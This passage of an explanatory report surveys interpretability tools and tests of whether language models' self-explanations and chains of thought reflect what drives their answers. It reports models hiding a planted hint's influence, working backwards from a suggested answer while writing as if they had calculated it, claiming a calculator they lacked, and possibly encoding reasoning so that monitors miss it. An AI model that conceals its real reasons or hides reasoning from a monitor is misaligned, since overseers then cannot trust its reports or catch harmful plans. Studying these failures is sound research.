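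After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who hadn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The chart group already reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust during the experiment didn't differ significantly between the groups. The final difference was also the only significant result (p = 0.042) among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. If the chart did raise trust, the increase would not be clearly good, because people who saw the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

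### A chart that changes with each message

The 2026 experiment had 246 participants and used Llama-3.1-8B. Everyone first chatted without a chart. In a second session, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a static one computed from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation began, and 80 had one that changed after every message. The changing chart came with a panel showing how a selected trait had developed and signals marking the largest change. Each person talked to an ordinary assistant in one session and, in the other, to a chatbot instructed to be bold, show opinions and play any character.

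Participants rated the six traits before the conversation, from the chatbot's instructions, and again afterwards. The researchers computed each person's error as

error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² ]

where the sum runs over the six traits. People with either chart had smaller errors than people without one. The effect size d, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, was −0.49 for the ratings before the conversation. For the ratings afterwards, which the researchers compared with the average score over the whole conversation, it was −0.36. On that last measure, the changing chart also did better than the static one, with d = −0.32. These are modest effects, and the benefit was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing chatbot.

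### Participants' answers were marked against the chart

The "score" in the error formula is the score shown on the chart. Before the conversation, people in both chart groups could see the chart while they made their ratings. Karny and colleagues describe this part as mainly a comprehension check. Seeing the chart would bring people's ratings closer to its scores even if those scores were wrong.

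The researchers argue that the ratings after the conversation are different because participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't simply copy a chart that showed one moment at a time. This is partly right, since combining many readings takes more effort than copying one. But the panel for the changing chart plotted a trait's score at every turn, so users could estimate the average by eye. The form also asked them to rate each trait's "activation level", which is what the chart showed. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow the chart for ten minutes and roughly remember it, but not that they understood the chatbot's behaviour any better.

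One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 paid little attention to the chart, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the researchers counted this as the largest possible error on that trait, although they agree that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. They think the activations revealed something that wasn't visible in the text. It is at least as likely that the score was wrong for these replies or that its zero point was in the wrong place. Nobody independent rated the replies, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

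The same doubt applies to the first session, when nobody had a chart. Participants' average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 after they chatted with the ordinary assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 after they chatted with the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues infer that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people form an accurate picture of it. But if the scores described the replies badly, careful readers' estimates would also move further from the scores.

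People without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the model, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those with a chart did not. The researchers say that the chart tempers overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and not in the others is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups. Whether the first group was overconfident also depends on whether the scores are right. Trust also rose in the group without a chart, whereas in 2025 the people with a chart ended up more trusting.

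In a better experiment, independent readers would rate the chatbot's replies without seeing the scores. Researchers would then test whether people with the chart agree with those readers more often, or predict the next reply more accurately, than people without it.

For now, the chart is best understood as a display of the model's state just before it replies. Labels such as "toxic" and "empathetic" turn that state into a prediction of behaviour, but neither experiment tested that prediction against the replies. The chart doesn't show what causes the behaviour, because activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. Karny and colleagues cite earlier work that causally linked such vectors to behaviour, but in their own checks they only read the activations. They also warn that a company could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer.

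### TalkTuner and the model's picture of its user

TalkTuner, a prototype from Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab, shows what a chatbot has inferred about the person using it. According to Weaver's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), the idea arose when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. She and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal representation of her gender.

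TalkTuner is a chat interface built on one of Meta's Llama models. Probes estimate attributes such as the user's age, gender, education and income from the model's activations, and a panel beside the chat shows each estimate with a confidence level. The estimates change during the conversation. For example, mentioning a transistor radio might change a user's estimated age to "older adult". Users can also correct an estimate with a slider, which changes the model's internal representation of them.

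The panel alone, like the MIT chart, only shows a state. With the sliders, the user can test whether that state affects the model's answers. Suppose she asks what to wear, moves the gender slider from male to female and asks again. If the advice changes from a suit to a dress, she has made a small intervention like the one that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". She would need to repeat it several times and check that moving an irrelevant slider doesn't have the same effect. This would give her evidence that the model's representation of her gender affects its advice, but it wouldn't show the steps in between.

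Viégas and Wattenberg tested TalkTuner with 19 students, and seven said explicitly that it made the model more transparent. Some felt uneasy about being analysed, but one preferred to see and adjust the model's picture of her rather than have it stay hidden. A study this small can show how people react to the display, but not whether it improves their decisions.

Weaver also reports that participants in an interpretability workshop worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. For example, if most of the older people in a probe's training data talked about radios, the probe might detect talk of radios and label it as age. The panel would then show the user an age estimate that the model hadn't made.

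### Steerling-8B and concepts built into a model

*Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, argues that developers who want reliable control over a model should design it to be interpretable from the start. Guide Labs released its own attempt at such a model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has 8 billion weights.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in, so it doesn't have to write strictly one token after another. After its last layer, a "concept module" rewrites the activation as a sum of separate parts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), these are about 33,000 concepts with names, about 100,000 that the model discovered during training, and a remainder. The model computes the score of each possible token from this sum by simple weighted addition, so the token's score z also divides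 exactly:

z = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Suppose the word "lion" gets 2.0 from a concept called "Wildlife", 1.0 from a discovered concept and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 3.5. Switching off "Wildlife" at this point would lower the score to 1.5. This result is exact because the model computes its output by adding these contributions.

Users can see the concepts on the company's chat platform, Clarity, which is unrelated to the startup with the alignment score. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) shows how a user can click on a passage to see which concepts the model used to write it, and can amplify or suppress a concept. When Plant and Guo asked about the fauna of Africa and amplified "Marine Sea Life", the answer shifted to fish.

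The company reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and that removing the rest has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that figure includes discovered concepts, which have no names from the library, so a person could not read all of it as named concepts. The company also says that Steerling detects named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a text containing a concept would score higher for it than a text without it about 96 times in 100. Like a successful probe, this is evidence that the information is present.

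The names come from another language model, so they could be misleading. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested this by giving people lists of the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the lists. The model-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names taken from other concepts. These results suggest that the names usually describe the words sensibly, but they don't establish that Steerling uses each concept only for what its name suggests.

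Guide Labs trains the model to activate concepts that match the labels on its training text. A GreaterWrong forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, goes further than this worry and suggests that such training could make Steerling look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This seems wrong for the model's last step, because changing a concept's contribution changes the token scores by simple arithmetic. But the model could learn to use the "Wildlife" concept to carry other information that helps it predict text, and a user would still see only that label.

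The layers before the concept module are also as hard to understand as those of any other model. If Steerling completed the sentence about Dallas, the display might show that a concept related to Texas contributed to "Austin", but it wouldn't show how the model got from "Dallas" to that concept, or whether it also used a shortcut. The display therefore shows the mechanism of the last step, but only the state that the earlier layers produced.

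Guide Labs also says that it can trace an output to the training data that led to it. Clarity shows users the passages of training text most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues tested the search by looking up 1,000 passages from the index, and the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is a good result for a search engine, but a passage can resemble an output without having influenced it.

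Making Steerling readable seems to have reduced its performance only slightly. The company says the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That would be impressive, but nobody seems to have published independent tests of the result or the concepts yet.

Such tests matter most for the uses the company suggests. Plant and Guo asked Steerling to describe a computer scientist and got a description of a man. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that one could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. The change shows that the concept affects which words the model uses. An employer would still have to give the model matched applications from men and women to test whether it treats them equally.

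## Models' own explanations of their answers

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. This takes only another message in the chat, not probes, trait vectors or specially built models. The reply is a *self-explanation*, the model's written account of why it gave an answer.

### How a model writes a self-explanation

When a loan officer asks a chatbot why it recommended refusing an application, the software gives the model the whole conversation, including the application, the recommendation and the new question. The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the recommendation, one token at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token, and it has no log of its earlier computation to look up.

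While the model writes the explanation, attention lets its layers use activations from earlier positions, including the one where it computed "refuse". The model may therefore have access to some trace of what produced the refusal, but its explanation need not depend on that trace. The model learned to predict text that people wrote, and later training rewarded answers that people or other models liked. Both kinds of training favour the sort of reason a person would give. Since lenders often refuse people with low incomes, the model is likely to write "her income is low" whether or not income affected its answer.

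Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that an explanation draws on whatever produced the answer. In one test from the experiments where the expert endorsed a wrong option, Eftekharizadeh inserted activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale, compared with 0.189 when the activations came from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting any activations at all, rather than from what they encoded about the expert's choice. The explanation might still use that information in some other way.

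A *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, can help cause that answer. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" becomes part of the input from which it computes "Austin". An explanation written after the answer cannot affect it and can at best accurately report how the model reached it.

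But a model can also write reasoning that makes no difference to its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them, then checking whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may normally use a written step but be able to do without it, like program C with its fallback calculation.

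### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model misdescribing its own computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed two separate routes. One put the sum near 92, and the other determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

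Carrying the one is a correct way to add, so most readers would accept the explanation, but the graph shows a different method.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add by developing its own internal steps for predicting the right next token, with no written version of those steps to imitate. Ordinary training never checks whether the model's explanations match the steps it uses.

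The model also used the last-digit route outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model completed a citation and had to work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the mismatch with the school method doesn't seem to be limited to one sum.

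In this case, the model did the sum without writing anything down. If it had written out the carrying before it answered, those steps could have been part of how it got to 95.

### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

A chain of thought can also misdescribe the computation. Anthropic compared an easy calculation with one too hard for the model to do directly. The easy one required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its text implied. For the hard one, which required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The graph is incomplete, so the model may have done some calculation that the researchers couldn't see.

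The researchers then added a hint to a problem that asked the model to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. The hint was that the user claimed to have got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, but its text read as if it had found the cosine first and then multiplied it by 5.

Interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the reasoning consistently ended at those answers. In the square-root problem, the model got the right answer no matter what they suggested.

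This is a more worrying failure than the one with 36 + 59. A student who checked the last step, 0.8 × 5 = 4, would find it correct and might take the result as independent confirmation of her wrong answer. But the researchers largely expected this behavior and designed the problem to elicit it. They haven't shown how often models do this in ordinary use.

### The hint test

Tracing every explanation in this way would take too long, so most researchers use a test that requires only the text. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a planted hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. The researchers pick the hinted option at random from those the model didn't choose the first time. If the model now switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation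 would mention it.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions and the hint changes 40 of the answers. The explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the hint, so the disclosure rate is 10 / 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 40 cases, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 12% to 38%. Some models also pick tokens partly at random, so a few answers may have switched to C by chance. If 5 of the 40 would have switched without a hint, there was no influence from the hint to report in those cases, and the rate should be 10 / 35, or 29%.

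An explanation can mention the hint while denying its influence, as in "The professor suggests C, but I will work it out independently," so a mention isn't always a disclosure. With a 25% rate, the other 75% of explanations leave out one cause that the researcher happens to know about, but the rest of what they say may be true.

### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied a version with six types of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on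 average than those that mentioned it, so readers can't treat length as evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

In his own study, Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models disclosed the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

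Explanations written after the answer did much worse in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. The experiments used small models, with reasoning mode switched off where there was one, and allowed only 48 tokens for explaining each choice. The table shows some rates from all three studies.

| Model | Text examined | Share that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 25% |
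| DeepSeek-R1 | Chain of thought | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Chain of thought | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Chain of thought | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explanation after the answer | 0.53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Explanation after the answer | 1.84% |
| Qwen3-8B | Explanation after the answer | 3.12% |

The last three figures cover all items on which the model chose the endorsed option, including some where it would have done so anyway. That could lower the rates a little, but it can't explain most of the gap. The short limit may also have reduced the number of mentions. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert much more often when it had rejected the expert's opinion, in 16.7% of cases, so it was evidently able to write about the expert.

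Rates from different studies may not be comparable. When Young applied three ways of classifying explanations to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06). The difference between 25% and 39.7% might come partly from how the explanations were classified.

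Young also searched for words that acknowledge the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A keyword search can't establish that, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. But the reason for the omission makes little difference to a user who sees only the final answer.

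How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage can't summarize how faithful a model's explanations are if the rate varies this much with the type of hint.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

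Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message. But AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, also read emails, notes and browsing histories, and any of these can influence an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with public weights on such cases. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also gets information about the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The information may be a plain summary, such as that the user is conservative, or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's politics.

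Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The chain of thought has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They calculate three rates:

- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of answers that match the user's preference
- the verbalised commitment rate (VCR), the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states the decision
- the unverbalised adoption rate (UAR), which is CFR × (1 − VCR)

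If 50 of 100 answers match the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of those, CFR is 0.5, VCR is 0.4 and UAR is 0.3. UAR is the most useful for someone monitoring an agent, because it measures how often an answer matches the user's views without the reasoning stating why.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, even though the wording was identical. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, although in some cases only because they disclosed less about preferences in the user's message.

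These results probably overstate how much the models conceal, because an answer can match a preference by coincidence, leaving the model no decision to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but a model might still take one on another occasion for unrelated reasons. If tools influence answers less than messages do, more of the matches in the tool condition will be coincidences, which would lower VCR there. This seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.77. A second judge model gave every model a higher VCR, so the exact rates depend on the judge, but the overall pattern was the same.

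### An explanation can leave something out and still be right

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider option C more carefully, and the model then finds a good argument for C. That argument may have produced the answer, even though the model would not have looked for it without the hint. An explanation that gives only the argument is incomplete, but every step in it could be true.

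In the cosine example, by contrast, the hint supplied the number 0.8, but the model wrote as if it had calculated it. Both explanations get the same score on the hint test. To tell them apart, a researcher could use the method of Lanham and colleagues, editing the argument for C to see whether the answer changes.

A reader who only wants to check whether C is correct needs just a good argument, but one who wants to know whether the model would have given another user the same answer also needs to know about the professor. A refused loan applicant may be in the second position. If the model decided against her because of a note from a colleague, and its explanation mentioned only her debts, she would not learn about the note, which is what she most needs to contest.

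Another way to test explanations is to change the evidence itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with eight models that answer questions about pictures. Software removed one object from each picture, such as a backpack. The researchers then measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers had moved:

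shift = ½ × Σ |p(before) − p(after)|

If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0), or 0.3. Explanations that reflect the evidence behind an answer should mention an object more often when removing it from the picture causes a large shift. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. A simpler test would fail an explanation only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object, but any explanation that listed everything in the picture would pass.

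Explanations written after the answer scored better on the correlation measure than chains of thought written before it, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the table of disclosure rates. The two kinds of test differ, since a backpack is ordinary evidence and a professor's opinion is a reason that a good explanation arguably shouldn't rest on. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could and asked for visible step-by-step text, so the result may not apply to reasoning models as normally used. And mentioning the backpack doesn't show that an explanation described its role correctly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that writing the explanation first makes it more faithful.

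### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training never compares explanations with computations, perhaps additional training can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took answers from existing interpretability methods and trained models to reproduce them. They used three types of question:

- What kind of text activates a particular feature?
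- How would the output change if someone replaced the activation at a particular place?
- How would the answer change if someone removed a particular part of the input?

The third type includes the hint test. In one example, the input contains "Hint: B", and the trained model has to predict what the answer would be without the hint. A reliable prediction would be more useful than a mention of the hint, because it would show whether the hint changed the answer.

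Li and colleagues tested whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. They trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe the features of the original Llama-3.1-8B, which they kept fixed. For the first score below, a judge model rates how closely descriptions of new features match reference descriptions. The second score measures how well a description of a whole activation predicts where in a text the original model's activations resemble that one. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

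| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained (best version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, especially on whole activations, which none of the models had trained on. Li and colleagues call this privileged access and report signs of it for all three types of question. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model related to the target, did just as well as the copy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having internal representations similar to the target's. The advantage is still useful in practice, because a model's developer usually has plenty of closely related models to train.

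The training roughly doubled the score on new features, which supports the view that models don't explain themselves well by default. But the training has limits as a way of getting self-explanations. The trained copy is no longer the same model as the target, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a user would be asking one model about another. The copy learns to answer narrow questions, not ones like "Why did you refuse?" The answers about features that it trains on come from automated descriptions, which can be wrong.

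### Reports that change with the wording of a tool

Models also write about their own condition while they work, for example that they are uncertain or stuck. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports depend on the facts or on the surrounding language. Four commercial models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also call a tool whose description said it would reset their processing state and relieve strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

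After a call to this tool, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. The drop was 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the other models. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had little effect on GPT-5.1's ratings and none on Claude Opus 4.5's. The first tool's description caused most of the drop. When Szeider kept the description but made the returned message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

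Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. Models were instructed in the tool's description to use it when they noticed elevated strain, so they would tend to call it when their ratings were unusually high, and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also rose more slowly over the entire session when the relief tool was available.

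The task remained impossible throughout the experiment, but the model's activations varied because the tool's description was part of its input. Szeider accepts that the ratings might accurately follow some internal state that soothing words can change. Whether or not they do, a supervisor couldn't use the ratings to judge how the work was going. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore the tool's language and report only on the success of the task.

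To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to know the model's internal state. One way is to insert a known concept into the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. If the model names the concept before its own text could have revealed it, the report must depend on the internal state. Researchers at Anthropic published experiments of this kind in 2025 and found that models sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which representations a model can put into words. This ability may well differ between kinds of information. For example, a model might correctly report that it is processing something about Texas but be unable to describe how it adds last digits.

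### Why incomplete reasoning may still be worth monitoring

Developers can have a person or another model check an AI agent's chain of thought for signs of harmful plans, even if it is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this can work because models have to write out some of their reasoning to do hard tasks.

The argument relies on the fact that each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can do in sequence before it has to output something. For a longer series, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Adopting a professor's answer takes hardly any steps, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Breaking into a computer network takes many, so parts of the plan will probably appear in the text. A 25% disclosure rate for hints therefore doesn't mean that a monitor would miss three-quarters of such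 plans.

The monitor also needs to see only part of a plan to detect it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has a 25% chance of appearing in recognisable form. If the chances were independent, all 20 would stay hidden only about 0.3% of the time. But they may not be independent, because training that discourages a model from writing about one forbidden step probably discourages it from writing about the others too.

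Some evidence supports this worry. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young also cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. The reasoning would then still pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues say it must, but the monitor wouldn't recognise it.

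Gema and colleagues asked two other models to detect when an answer followed a user's preference, with and without access to the chain of thought. Access measurably helped the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference came in the user's message. It helped the older GPT-4o-mini whether the preference came in a message or through a tool. A model can easily tailor an answer to someone's politics without writing the decision down, so this result doesn't refute the argument about hard tasks. But it suggests that monitors will have trouble detecting subtle bias, which doesn't require an elaborate plan.

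The argument also depends on models still needing to write out their reasoning for some tasks. As they become able to do more within their layers, they can solve harder tasks without having to write any reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

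## Turning activations into text

If a model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer, its activations may still contain the missing information. Researchers can use a probe to check the activations for one piece of information, which they choose in advance. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in text that anyone can read.

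The verbaliser has to take in an activation as well as words. Researchers put a placeholder in its prompt and replace the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation. The activation then acts like an unfamiliar word, and training adjusts the verbaliser's weights until it produces useful text about activations inserted this way.

The two main kinds of verbaliser are *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation, and *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which describe an activation without being asked a specific question. NLA developers judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

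### Asking an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle's prompt might contain the layer number, three placeholders for activations from a film review, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" In one of the oracle's first layers, software adds each activation v to the list h that the oracle has computed for the placeholder:

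h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence on the oracle.

The training data had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it was told to use. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. In more than half, it had to write the words just before or after the place the activation came from. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like from any collection of text.

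The text the model was reading contains the answers to all these questions. An oracle is more useful if it can report something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 models that had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. They also tested models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for publicly available models correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so about 35% of the time.

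An oracle can therefore extract information stored in a model's weights and absent from the prompt, but most of its answers in these tests were wrong. It also doesn't indicate which answers to trust, because its training never rewarded it for expressing uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. They recommend having the oracle score each possible answer if the auditor can list them. Otherwise, the auditor can sample twenty answers and see how often they agree.

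Even when an activation oracle answers correctly, its answer may not come from the activation's deeper content. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an independent test in which a model received arithmetic problems with or without a necessary fact. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers looked for neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The model's state at such a phrase should differ between the two versions, but the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It may have been relying on the nearby words, which it had learned to reconstruct in training.

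An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models tend to censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Even when its answers concerned the activations, they were often too vague to be useful. In one test, a judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

But oracles do extract some information from activations. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the push, but a language model that read the text did not.

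### How an NLA describes and rebuilds an activation

The question put to an oracle can influence its answer. If an auditor asks whether a model takes its user to be Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question made that plausible. An NLA isn't given a question that could suggest an answer.

Anthropic released the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues. Slava Chalnev had independently arrived at a very similar method. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code, often a much shorter list of numbers. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a passage of English.

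The developers first choose a layer of the target model, the model they want to understand. For the three Claude models in the paper, they chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The NLA then learns to describe activations from that layer, one position at a time. Because it covers only that layer, it can miss information present only in other layers.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model. When prompted to describe the activation at the placeholder, it writes four or five short passages. It picks tokens partly at random, so it may describe the same activation differently each time.

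The *reconstructor* is another copy of the target model, cut off after the chosen layer. It reads only the description, not the original text or activation. To estimate the original activation, software multiplies the reconstructor's activation at the last token by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers, both learned in training. The two models work like one person describing a picture over the phone and another drawing it.

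### Starting from Claude's summaries

Plain copies of the target model did this badly. The verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies some ordinary training first, which they call a warm start.

Researchers cut off passages of text at random points, ran the target model on each passage and saved the activation at its last token. They also gave the passages to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. One passage, about sixteenth-century Korea, stopped in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude wrote that the next text had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty, and that the passage was a formal historical narrative.

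The verbaliser then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so at this stage the verbaliser was imitating guesses about what a model might be using. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Rewarding descriptions that work

The main stage of training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

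L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error.

Developers can train the reconstructor in the usual way, by making small changes to its weights that reduce the error. They can't train the verbaliser this way, because it affects the error only through a series of separate word choices. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high reward more likely. When Anthropic trained NLAs on publicly available models, the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller errors received higher rewards. If four descriptions led to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training would make the last one more likely and the first one less likely.

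Reinforcement learning tends to remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, and the verbaliser learned to end every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, because a sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation.

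Nothing in the loss requires the text to make sense to people. If a string of gibberish let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, it would earn the same reward as a clear sentence. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers did end up writing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The developers therefore also subtract a penalty from the reward when the verbaliser moves away from the way it wrote after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld explain that this penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next token with its earlier ones:

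KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

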